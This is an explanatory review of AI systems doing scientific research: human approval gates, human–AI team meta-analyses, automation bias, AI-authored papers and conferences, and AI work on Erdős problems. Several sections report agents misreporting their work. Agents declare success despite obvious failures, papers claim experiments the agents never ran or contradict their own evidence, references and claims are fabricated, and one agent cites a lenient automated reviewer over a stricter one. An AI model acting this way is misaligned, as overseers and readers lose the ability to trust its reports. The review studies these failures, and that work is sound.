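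In an earlier version of the system, a detailed profile of the dataset also improved the model's questions before any investigator chose among them. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) compared questions the model proposed with the profile to questions it proposed from only the dataset's name and a broad topic. With the profile, 69 of 79 questions (87%) were feasible. Without it, 34 of 82 (41%) were, and the most common fault was relying on variables that did not exist.

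Even a larger ablation of the same design would not show what the person contributed at a gate. HLER also had approval agents, additional AI components that were active only at the gates. Nobody tested a version in which another language model could refuse a paper, or in which someone refused papers at random. Even random refusals would reduce the number of failures, because the scoring rule does not count a defective paper that nobody approves. To assess the investigators' judgement, one would need to know how many defective papers they stopped and how many sound papers they turned down.

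### How much effort a gate deserves

Zhu and colleagues also present a mathematical model of how an investigator should divide a fixed amount of effort. For each stage of the research, a share λ goes to a gate at that stage. The rest, 1 − λ, goes to general oversight of the whole workflow. They assume that the quality of the stage's output is

Q = Q₀ × exp(ψZ(1 − λ)) × exp(−χ n e^(−ψA λ))

Q₀ is the quality before any oversight, ψA is the productivity of effort at the gate, and ψZ is its productivity in general oversight. The model generates n candidate outputs for the stage, such as n possible research questions. A high χ means the candidates are all about equally good, and a low χ means a few may be much better than the rest. The product χn is the burden of coordinating the candidates, which lowers quality unless somebody spends effort at the gate.

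Each extra bit of effort at the gate reduces this burden but takes effort away from general oversight. The best division is where the gain and the loss are equal. Taking the logarithm of Q and setting its derivative with respect to λ to zero gives χ n ψA e^(−ψA λ) = ψZ, and therefore

λ* = (1/ψA) log(χ n ψA / ψZ)

where log is the natural logarithm. As an invented example, let χ = 2, n = 3, ψA = 2 and ψZ = 3. The fraction is then 12/3 = 4, and λ* is half of log 4, or about 0.69. The investigator should spend roughly 69% of the available effort at the gate and 31% on general oversight. With six candidates instead of three, the formula gives 1.04, which is more than the total available, so all of the effort should go to the gate.

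If χ and n are both 1, the fraction is 2/3 and its logarithm is negative. A share can't be negative, so the best value of λ is zero and the stage should have no gate. Zhu and colleagues call this case full automation and say that it describes existing autonomous research systems. But when λ is zero, 1 − λ is one, so the investigator still puts all their effort into watching the workflow, which makes them a human on the loop. The model holds the investigator's total effort constant, so it has no case without people and can't be used to find when their absence would be best.

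The unconstrained version in the experiment doesn't match the zero case either, because the system had no gates and also ran from stage to stage unsupervised. A closer match is the tool in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026), which was built for watching an automated research system and applied to 103 papers that the system had written. The tool charts the weaknesses that an automated reviewer found, how topics changed over time and which papers look most novel, so that a researcher can decide which to read. It does not hold up any paper or check any claim. Because the charts rely on the automated reviewer's reports and scores, a flaw the reviewer missed is likely to go unnoticed.

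Another surprise is that the formula's recommended gate is no larger for unfamiliar data. The model's familiarity with a dataset affects Q₀ but cancels out of λ*. Zhu and colleagues derive their prediction about the historical registers from the further assumption that a run fails when Q falls below some threshold. A gate then prevents a failure only if it raises Q above the threshold, so it would help most where many runs fall just short. If a dataset were so unfamiliar that every run fell far short, the gates would prevent no failures.

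Nobody has measured χ, ψA or ψZ for a real research team, so a team can't yet use the formula to decide how to divide its time. The formula does imply that gates are more useful when there are many candidates to sort and less useful when general supervision works well, which is plausible.

### Does adding a person usually help?

HLER's gates put people in charge of a machine's work, and many experiments have tested similar combinations of people and AI on other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in average performance using Hedges' g, which is expressed in standard deviations. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23).

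When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination was better than both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse (g = −0.54). Both effects appeared in one experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for two tasks. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. People scored 81% at classifying bird pictures, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong moments.

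These experiments mostly tested AI systems older than today's. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss was no longer detectable when the 2024 analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. But the loss reappears in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers a much larger set of studies, from 420 papers on generative AI. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, they did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35).

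AutoAnalysis is itself an example of automated research with human checks. People registered the protocol in advance, and AI agents then searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers. People checked 30 papers at each step, which AutoAnalysis describes as a sanity check rather than a formal test of reliability. The results agree with those from 2024, which come from almost entirely different papers, so it is less likely that errors by the agents produced the main finding.

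Neither analysis contradicts the HLER results. The HLER experiment found that people and AI working together did better than the AI alone. It did not include economists working without AI, so it can't show that the combination beats both. If experienced economists are still better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at judging an identification strategy, the meta-analyses suggest that adding them would help. They also suggest that this gain would shrink, and perhaps turn into a loss, as models overtake people at that task. However, the comparisons measure only performance, and a team may keep a person in charge for legal or ethical reasons even if this reduces accuracy somewhat.

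How people and machines divide the work also seems to matter. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI divided the work, although those studies may also have differed in other ways. HLER divides the work by assigning reasoning to the model, calculation to code and decisions to the investigator.

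### Narrowing the choice and learning from results

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) divided decisions between people and AI differently. They asked 1,600 people to play a game in which a fire spreads across a forest of 100 tiles and the player puts out one burning tile at a time. An AI agent scored every burning tile from 0 to 1, and players could choose only among tiles that scored within a set margin of the best one. With a margin of 0, the player almost always had to follow the AI. With a margin of 1, the player could choose any burning tile.

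The AI alone did much better than people alone. But with a margin of about 0.1, players given the limited choice did about 30% better than people without help and 2.3% better than the AI alone. People added something even though the AI was the stronger player, which would not have been expected from the meta-analyses. The players did not have to judge when to trust the AI, because they could not choose the moves it rated worst.

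The advantage over the AI is small, and picking the best of several dozen margins, as Straitouri and colleagues did, tends to exaggerate it. They also call the game a toy task. They could find the right margin by trial and error because a game gives a clear score within minutes, but a research group may need years to learn whether it chose a good question. At HLER's question gate, the investigator similarly picks from a short list the model has drawn up, but nobody has tuned the length of that list to produce better research.

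Slow feedback may also make people worse at reviewing. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and finds that only ten had any condition that gave participants the right answer after each case. A typical participant did 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never found out how often the AI was right. Human–AI combinations tended to beat the better of the two alone when participants got both feedback and explanations from the AI (g = 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero), but did clearly worse when participants got explanations without feedback (g = −0.31).

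Berger and colleagues conclude that the earlier literature underestimates what people and AI could achieve together. None of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so feedback may not have caused the difference. If it did, the finding is encouraging for work such as checking code, where a test soon shows who was right, but less so for an investigator at HLER's identification gate, who may never learn whether a credible-looking design gave the right answer.

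The timing of the person's contribution may matter too. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies in health care. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one party finished and handed the case to the other. A gate like HLER's is a handover of this second kind. The same article cites a randomised study in which people working with AI screened cancer patients for trials as accurately as people reading the records by hand, and much faster. Combining people with AI can therefore be worthwhile for the speed even if it doesn't reduce errors.

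### Automation bias and the audit of reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The 2024 meta-analysis mentions it as a possible reason why human-machine combinations disappoint, along with the opposite error of ignoring good advice. Ding and colleagues reviewed the research on both errors in August 2026. They conclude that human review is another stage of verification and, like any other stage, needs evidence that it is reliable.

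The cited studies show several ways a reviewer can fail. In a large behavioural experiment by Naito and Shirado, people who treated an AI as an authority on what would happen gave up guaranteed rewards, and kept doing so after its predictions had failed. A study by He and colleagues found that people who overestimated their own skill relied on the AI too little. The obvious remedies are unreliable. Explanations help people tell good advice from bad only under some conditions, and one exercise meant to reveal a model's weaknesses made people trust it less even when it was right.

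Reviewers also can't catch errors that don't show in the material they review. Wang and Wang studied a coding agent that received feedback from people who saw only what its programs produced. The agent completed none of the full tasks, because many different faults in the code could cause the same visible problem. Once the feedback drew on the code itself, the agent could fix its errors. An investigator who reads only a finished manuscript has a similarly limited view. HLER keeps the scripts behind every estimate, which makes it possible to check them but doesn't ensure that anyone does.

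A record marked only "approved" doesn't show whether the reviewer examined the work. A useful audit would measure how often the reviewer passes sound work and how often they pass defective work, because these two rates determine what review adds to reliability. One way to measure them would be to slip papers known to be sound and papers with known flaws into the reviewer's normal queue.

The HLER experiment provides part of such an audit, because three independent reviewers judged the papers after the investigators had. If the investigators stopped 19 defective papers and let 16 through, they missed 46% of the defective ones. If they stopped more, they missed a smaller share. The other rate is unknown. Zhu and colleagues also did not record how long the investigators spent at each gate, what they looked at or whether two of them would have reached the same decision. Their figure of about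 a dollar per run covers only model use, so the cost of the human review is unknown.

Ding and colleagues describe proposals for making review more than a formality. One is to add deliberate friction, so that reviewers must stop and think before they accept a suggestion. Another is to specify in advance what each reviewer must verify, what information they will see and how the organisation will track their accuracy. Friction takes time, which adds to the human share in the speed formula.

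### Should AI check people instead?

Mohammad Hosseini, who teaches preventive medicine at Northwestern University, thinks that adding human decision points to an autonomous system is the wrong goal. In a Newsday opinion piece, he argues that science doesn't need autonomous AI tools, and that developers should build systems that verify and strengthen human scientists' work. He calls this AI in the loop, a term Natarajan and colleagues use in a similar way. In his view, people who check a machine's output become an add-on to an activity that should be theirs, and may eventually lose control over what counts as science.

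He also disputes the practical case for autonomy. Claims that it saves money often leave out the cost of paying people to supervise the process and verify the results, and HLER's cost per run leaves this out too. He doubts that autonomous research would help much with a problem like climate change, because people already know enough to act and the tools produce a lot of weak material that somebody has to sort.

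The evidence on automation bias gives his proposal some support. A scientist who designed a study knows the reasoning behind it, and may be better able to judge an AI's objection than a reviewer who sees the finished paper for the first time. The HLER run on rural health insurance also gives it some support, since the automatic check on the trends would have been just as useful to an economist who had designed the study without AI.

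But the same run shows that an AI checker needs checking too. The language model had the result of that check and still understated the problem in its early drafts. A scientist might dismiss a correct objection or accept a false one, so scientists would still have to work out when to trust the machine. Hosseini's arrangement would also keep people doing most of the work, giving up much of the speed that makes automation attractive. He would probably accept that, as he suggests that a slower, human-centred science may do less harm. No version of the HLER experiment had economists do the research and AI check it, so its results don't show which arrangement is better.

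## Research papers written by AI agents

HLER's investigators could reject a paper before it left the system. Other systems take a project from idea to finished manuscript without this approval step, so readers must do the checking. Most of this work is in machine learning, where experiments are computer programs and agents need no laboratory. Agents can now carry out and write up a study in this field, but their papers often misreport what they did, and they usually choose small questions.

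### How the AI Scientist writes a paper

The Japanese company Sakana AI released the first version of its AI Scientist in 2024. People gave it template code, a small working program for experiments on one topic. A language model proposed hypotheses. A coding assistant then changed the template to test them and ran the experiments in sequence. The language model analysed the results and drafted a manuscript, which an automated reviewer scored.

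The second version, from 2025, started from a general idea instead of a template. It searched the literature for similar work, tried several versions of an experiment in parallel and developed the most promising ones further. A conference workshop accepted one of its papers. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, and getting a paper accepted at one is usually easier than at the conference itself.

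Lu and colleagues published the current account of the AI Scientist in 2026. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026), which describes Sakana's next system, reports that Lu's team also tested the automated reviewer on papers that came out after its language model's training data ended. On older papers, the model might have remembered which ones a conference had accepted.

In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) points out that people still chose the research area in these demonstrations and selected which outputs to show, much as Lenat selected the run of AM that he published. Fujimura built a system that formulates its own question, and reported all five of its final runs. Each produced a paper without research input from people, and AI reviewers who read only the papers judged them to be at or near workshop level. But during 13 earlier trial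 runs, the subjects of the papers changed considerably when Fujimura reworded the one- or two-sentence instruction about the research area. Even a short human instruction may therefore determine much of what such a system studies.

The material that people supply at the start may also affect quality. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) gave their system a published paper and its code and had it look for an improvement. An automated reviewer scored the resulting papers at 5.75, compared with 3.30 for the first version of the AI Scientist and 2.75 for the second, which had no template. However, Jr. AI Scientist also used a newer coding agent, which may explain part of the difference.

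Jr. AI Scientist keeps changing its method until the result beats the original paper's, for up to 50 attempts. If a useless change has a 5% chance of beating the original by luck, the chance that at least one of 50 such changes does so is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, and a paper that reported only that change would appear to show progress. The Agentic Scientist can guard against this by testing the selected program on data that the search never used. It also has one agent write down the hypothesis and the criteria for testing it before another agent runs the experiment.

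Lange and colleagues acknowledge that fully autonomous agents consider too narrow a range of ideas and tend to make small improvements to a score, so they designed their system to let researchers steer it. They used a development version to write a paper about a way of training neural networks, and the ALIFE 2026 conference accepted it. People had edited and verified the paper to a limited extent, so the acceptance doesn't show what the system could have achieved alone.

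### What Agents4Science accepted

Most journals and conferences don't allow an AI system to be an author. In October 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI held Agents4Science, a conference at which every paper had to have an AI system as its main author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. The organisers received 253 complete submissions. Three language models scored each one from 1 to 6, and the 79 papers with an average of at least 4 went to a human expert. The organisers then accepted 48.

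Human co-authors had to estimate AI's share of the work at each of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. They put it at 95% or more at every stage for 59 submissions (23.3% of all submissions) and 7 accepted papers (14.9% of those accepted). The conference therefore accepted about 12% of the almost entirely AI-made papers (7 of 59) and 21% of the rest (41 of 194).

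Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better work tended to involve people more. But the numbers are small, and a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than 10% of the time if the AI's share made no difference. The gap nearly disappears if we count all papers in which AI did more than half of the work at every stage, which made up 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers.

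Even a clear gap would not show that human involvement improved the papers. The authors estimated the AI's share of the work themselves, and some may have exaggerated it because the conference was for AI-led research. Authors who left nearly everything to AI may also have been less experienced or less interested in the result.

The screening by language models is another obstacle, because no human expert judged the other 174 papers. If the models tended to favour or penalise papers that AI had written alone, the acceptance rates would partly reflect that tendency. The models also disagreed considerably, with Gemini 2.5 Pro giving an average score of 4.23 and GPT-5 an average of 2.30. On the papers that human experts also scored, Gemini's scores differed from the experts' by 2.73 points on average, and GPT-5's by 0.91. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer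 suspected that its experiments were unfinished or that it showed only the favourable results.

The organisers also searched the web for every reference. They found a match for all references in 111 submissions (44%), and the other 142 (56%) had at least one suspect reference. The 56% is a share of submissions, not of references. A search can miss a real but obscure source, and it doesn't check whether a real source supports the claim it is cited for. Some authors reported that a high proportion of the references their AI produced were invented or barely relevant.

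One scientist told Science News, in *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science*, that the accepted papers she saw were technically correct "but they were neither interesting nor important". Silvia Terragni, an engineer at the company Upwork, disagreed that AI lacks ideas. She had asked ChatGPT for paper topics after describing her company's problems, which pointed the model to problems that already mattered to somebody. One of its suggestions became one of the conference's top three papers. Min Min Fong, an economist who used AI for a study of car towing in San Francisco, said it sped up the computation but kept using the wrong date for the city's new fees, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by AI*.

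An accepted paper also shows little about how often a system fails. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports on four research ideas that AI agents pursued with as little human help as possible. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth led to a paper published by Agents4Science. One recurring fault was that the agents declared success despite obvious failures.

### The community of AI researchers on alphaXiv

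A much larger experiment ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, a website where researchers discuss preprints (papers that have not yet been through peer review). Agents from 35 laboratories published 936 studies. People chose the models, the broad themes and the budgets. According to Times Higher Education, the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses, and each agent usually led one study from the literature review to publication. This comes close to level 4 on King's scale, research-programme autonomy, but only for research that can be done entirely on a computer. According to Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), the laboratories themselves reported how much people intervened during the work.

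The organisers compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar recent preprints by people. The Russian-language report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives the average scores out of 10:

| Criterion | Agents' papers | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
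| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

Two AI judges gave these scores based on the text of each paper, without being told who had written it. The higher scores for rigour show that the agents' manuscripts were more convincing to language models, but they are weak evidence that the experiments were sound, because a well-written manuscript can hide a fault in the code.

When the agents reviewed each other's manuscripts by the text alone, they overlooked errors in the experimental code. When they followed up important objections by rerunning the code and checking the data, they overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, according to Báo Mới. Each of these cases had already drawn a serious objection, so the share for all 936 papers may be much lower. In the final week, one laboratory started a journal whose agent reviewers ran the code behind each submission, and they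 caught faults that text-only review had missed.

The agents often withdrew mistaken claims publicly before publishing, and they reported negative findings as often as positive ones. Bisht and colleagues complain that journals publish too few failed experiments, and an open archive of this kind would help fill that gap.

The human papers scored only 0.4 points higher on novelty, but Times Higher Education reports that 89% of them introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. It does not say who or what classified the papers. If a language model did, the figure has the same weakness as the scores. The direction of the difference is at least consistent with the organisers' observation that, without human direction, the agents clustered around small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and minor variants of existing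 benchmarks. Limited budgets may explain part of this, since small models are cheap to experiment on.

### Papers that don't match the work behind them

A reviewer who has the code can check whether the agent did what its paper claims. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes such a test, in which nine agents each submitted 15 papers on open research problems. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed every integrity check. In 90 submissions the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not completed.

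The standard is strict, since a single fault fails a paper. Results differed greatly between models. Of the 15 papers by GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, 11 passed, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 for Claude Opus 5.5. None of the other six agents' papers passed. This gives some support to a prediction from the alphaXiv experiment that stronger models will remove many coding and execution errors, and it means that failure rates from older models are a poor guide to the newest ones.

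High scores from automated reviewers need to be read with these faults in mind. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports a 91.9% acceptance rate for its system's papers and concludes that the system works at the level of an expert, but the acceptance decisions came from an automated reviewer called ScholarPeer, not a conference. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites another study in which 10 of 37 manuscripts from autonomous systems passed automated review. Human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted work.

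### Agents on unpublished research questions

In July 2026 Peter Kirgis and colleagues reported a test, which they call a shadow evaluation, that avoided some of these problems. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains how it works. Researchers who had written two unpublished machine-learning papers wrote down their main research questions. Agents then tried to answer the same questions without seeing the papers, and the researchers reviewed the results. Because the answers were not public, the agents could not have learned them in training or found them online. The reviewers had also spent months working on the questions.

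The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and a separate run used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to test whether the findings depended on the model. They had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing credits and web access, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. They did the engineering without help, reading the literature, setting up the computers, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers.

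The original authors reviewed both papers and rejected them, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised weak experiments, unsupported conclusions and writing so dense that they couldn't tell which results mattered. The agents had proposed some research directions that the reviewers found impressive, but dropped them after quick tests on poor or artificial data. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that.

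More automated review would probably not have solved this. The agents used several AI reviewing tools, which raised many of the problems the experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text, when addressing the criticism required a different experiment. On one paper, the agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance in ten rounds of revision, but the agent gave too much weight to a more lenient tool and cited it in its final report. Money was not the constraint either, since the runs used only $1,130 and $1,235 of the budget. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline.

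Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. One reviewer, David Africa, co-authored the evaluation. These biases could have lowered the scores, but they can't explain the unspent budget or the abandoned directions, which the team found in the agents' logs. The logs are therefore better evidence of what went wrong than the scores are.

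### Judgement at turning points

Kirgis and colleagues' agents were given a worthwhile question but made poor decisions about how to pursue it. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Sci∏vot*, tested such decisions separately. For about half a year, senior researchers ran agents on 26 projects in six scientific fields, reviewing the agents' work several times a day and correcting them when they went wrong. The team built 248 cases from the records. Each case gives a model the project's history before a correction, along with two plans: the agent's original and one based on the researcher's correction. The model must choose the one more likely to advance the research.

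In one case, a small language model scored zero on three groups of programming problems, and the agent planned to try a larger model. The senior researcher kept the small one and asked for suitable tasks. A later audit found that the scoring program had never extracted the model's answers. The same faulty program would have scored the larger model. The agent's plan was reasonable if the scores were correct, but the agent had not checked them.

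With the project's history and a medium setting for how long they reasoned, four of the five models did worse than guessing, which would be right half the time. The best result with the history, for any model at any setting, was 63.5%, compared with 73.4% for researchers who had not worked on the projects.

At the medium setting, every model was less accurate with the project's history than without it, possibly because the history contains the agent's own mistaken assumptions. In a cloth simulation project, the agent had fixed four of six parameters at zero in every earlier run and then treated this as a rule, although nobody had measured the values. A model that reads this history may accept the assumption because it appears so often. If so, a fresh reviewer who sees less of the history could sometimes be more useful than one who sees all of it.

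These scores don't measure how well models make research decisions in general. In every case a person had corrected an agent, so the agent's plan is always the wrong answer. The team also kept almost only cases that models sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. A project's later history can support the researcher's correction, but it can't show what the original plan would have produced. The comparison with people is more informative because they were given the same two plans, but it too applies only to this selection of difficult cases.

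Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents often ignored evidence in 619 tasks in which the researchers had annotated every step, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* The agents also made claims without any supporting evidence in 53% of these tasks.

Agents' weak judgement limits the speed of research as well as its quality. An agent can run experiments all night, but a person who has to review each project several times a day can supervise only a few. Sun and colleagues therefore regard better judgement as necessary for running many projects at once.

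### Novelty and variety

A paper can be correct and add nothing new, so novelty has to be measured separately. Judging it from a proposal is risky. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes tests with models from 2024 and 2025 in which reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel but less feasible than researchers' ideas. When experts carried out the ideas, the advantage disappeared, and reviewers rated the finished human projects higher. The survey found no later results for this test, so it is unclear whether current models would show the same pattern.

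A hundred ideas may each look new, but if they all resemble each other, science gains much less than a hundred new ideas. Bisht and colleagues tested the variety of AI models' answers by giving 12 leading models from four providers the same tasks in two natural sciences. The models had to interpret results in some tasks and propose new hypotheses in others. In both, their answers were similar in meaning.

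Bisht and colleagues attribute this to training on human preferences, which rewards answers that raters find familiar. They cite Kirk and colleagues, who found that such training reduces the variety of a model's output. The convergence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the models also learned from much of the same literature. Similar answers may still be good ones, since several models may converge on a hypothesis because the evidence favours it. But a laboratory that asks four companies' models for ideas can't assume that their answers are independent.

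Variety can also shrink when people remain in charge. Hao and colleagues (2026), cited by Bisht and colleagues, found that scientists who used AI published more than others and received 4.84 times as many citations, but the range of topics narrowed and engagement between scientists fell by 22%. Even if AI caused only part of these differences, they suggest that a scientist may gain from adopting AI tools while the field as a whole explores less. Individual choices alone would then not correct the narrowing.

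The variety of topics may depend on who sets them. In the alphaXiv experiment, where people from 35 laboratories chose the themes, the agents covered about as wide a range of topics as human researchers did, despite introducing few new concepts. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) describes another community of agents, Research City, in which no person intervened between the opening of a call for proposals and the first project reports. A coordinator called the mayor based each later call on the papers that the laboratories had already written. The laboratories converged on the subject of building a large model from a smaller trained one, and the calls narrowed along with their work.

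The two communities differed in many other ways, and Research City's papers have had no external review. A direct test would compare two groups of the same agents with the same budget, with people choosing the themes for one and agents choosing them for the other.

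## The Erdős problems: machine proofs sorted by people

The agents in the alphaXiv experiment chose their own hypotheses, which tended to be modest. In mathematics, agents can instead work on questions that a person posed decades ago. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, scattered across his papers and other people's. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began to collect them on a website. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted 1,217 problems on the site, 652 of them unsolved.

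The list is useful for comparing people and machines because nobody can change the problems to fit the solutions. Each problem also has its own page with a status and a public discussion, where anyone can examine a claimed solution.

Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that calling an Erdős problem "open" roughly means at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. An "open" problem may therefore already have been solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). GPT-5 had found ten solutions that people had already published.

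### From 700 problems to four new answers

Two months later, Google DeepMind tried every problem then marked open, using Aletheia, a research agent that runs on the model Gemini Deep Think. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) explains that one part of Aletheia generates a solution, another checks it and a third revises it, until the checker approves or the attempts reach a limit. All three work in ordinary language rather than Lean, and the checker is itself a language model, so it can be wrong.

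The run lasted from 2 to 9 December 2025. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how mathematicians assessed the output.

| Stage | Number | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Problems marked open | 700 | Bloom's website |
| Solutions judged potentially correct | 212 | Aletheia |
| Solutions that people could clearly grade | 200 | Mathematicians |
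| Technically correct | 63 | Mathematicians |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 | Mathematicians |
| Not found in earlier literature | 4 | Mathematicians |

The other 137 graded solutions (68.5%) had fundamental flaws. Fifty more were valid arguments about the wrong question, often a trivial one. Nobody had given Aletheia the website's definitions of technical terms, so it often used a different but legitimate meaning. Of the graded solutions, all of which Aletheia had approved, 31.5% were technically correct and 6.5% also answered the question Erdős meant. Nobody knows how many correct solutions the checker rejected, because the team could not have evaluated Aletheia's output on all 700 problems.

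Aletheia's answer to Problem 654 is correct but incomplete. Erdős asked whether, given n points in the plane with no four on one circle, at least one point must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia put half the points on a vertical axis, at heights of plus or minus powers of 3, and half on a horizontal axis, at plus or minus powers of 2. Each point on the vertical axis is equally far from both points in every mirror pair on the horizontal axis, so those n/2 points give only n/4 distances. The other n/2 − 1 points on its own axis add at most n/2 − 1 more. The total is below 3n/4, and the same holds for points on the horizontal axis, so the answer is no.

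No four of the points lie on a common circle, because the construction uses powers of 2 and 3. A circle crosses a line at most twice, so a circle through four of them would have to contain two points from each axis. A standard theorem about chords would then require a power of 3 to equal a power of 2.

But elsewhere Erdős had added the condition that no three points lie on one line, and Aletheia's points all lie on two lines. Aletheia also attempted the version with this condition and got it wrong, so the team counts 654 as partly solved. The team also counts 1040 as partly solved, and only 652 and 1051 as fully solved.

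### What each new result cost

The paper credits 18 of its authors with mathematical contributions. It describes the stages of their checking but not how many hours it took. A rough measure of the effort is that people had to go through 53 candidates for each of the four new results.

Most of the mathematicians on the first pass were not experts in the relevant areas, and they accepted some errors of judgement to work quickly. By 21 December they had essentially finished cutting the pool to 27. They must have cut at least 36 of the 63 technically correct solutions at this stage, presumably because those solutions plainly missed the point of the problem. Experts then examined the remaining 27 closely, about seven candidates for each new result, and consulted outside specialists when unsure whether a solution was new.

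Even experts did not always agree on whether a proof was correct. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first solution to Problem 1051. Four accepted a step justified by "standard comparison theorems", but the fifth thought the justification too loose, and discussion didn't settle the matter. The team published the output of another run instead.

The team's experts judged that none of the four results would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of a student exercise for someone who knew the literature. Only 1051 had some mathematical interest beyond the problem itself. People and AI later generalised it together and turned the result into a paper.

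### Searching for earlier solutions

Nine of the 13 correct answers were already in the literature. Aletheia found the published solution itself in five cases. In the other four, it worked out a solution, and people later found an earlier one. The answer to one of these problems, 1089, appears in a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors apparently didn't know they had solved an Erdős problem. Another, 397, is nearly identical to a question from the 2012 exam that helped select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

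Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure, not difficult. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) similarly describes the proofs that other AI systems produced in January 2026 as low-hanging fruit.

The longest and hardest part of the project was checking whether each solution was already known and whether it answered the intended question. The team's count of new results fell from nine to four as the team, outside experts and finally public readers found earlier work. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) still gives an intermediate count of five new solutions and eight known ones. None of the decreases came from an error in the mathematics, so for these problems novelty was harder to establish than correctness.

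A literature search can show that a result is not new by finding an earlier proof, but if it finds none, somebody may still have proved the result under another name or as a special case of a broader theorem. Feng and colleagues think it plausible that people had already found all the AI solutions that still looked new but had not bothered to publish them.

An AI system may also reproduce an argument from its training data without attribution, which the team calls "subconscious plagiarism". For the four rediscovered solutions, the team found no sign in Aletheia's reasoning logs that it had copied the published proof directly. But the logs can't show what the model absorbed during training, and Lean doesn't trace where an argument came from.

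### Problem 728

A Lean proof removes the kind of doubt that divided the five mathematicians over 1051. But people still had much to settle about problem 728, which concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. (The factorial 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.) The problem asks how large the gap a + b − n can be. If b equals n, both products are the same, so the gap can be as large as anyone likes. Erdős presumably wanted to exclude such easy cases, but the statement on the website was vague.

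*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) gives the history. On 4 January 2026 Kevin Barreto, also a mathematician on the Aletheia project, announced a Lean proof. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had produced an argument in ordinary language, which Harmonic's Aristotle system had used to write a formal proof. Participants in the online discussion concluded that the proof solved only one version of the problem, and agreed on which version should count. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version and received a positive answer. On 6 January Aristotle produced a second proof.

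This proof shows that the gap can lie between any two fixed positive multiples of log n for infinitely many n, even if a and b must both stay well below n. It sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so the gap is k. The original condition then holds exactly when one binomial coefficient, (m+k)!/(m! k!), divides another, (2m)!/(m! m!).

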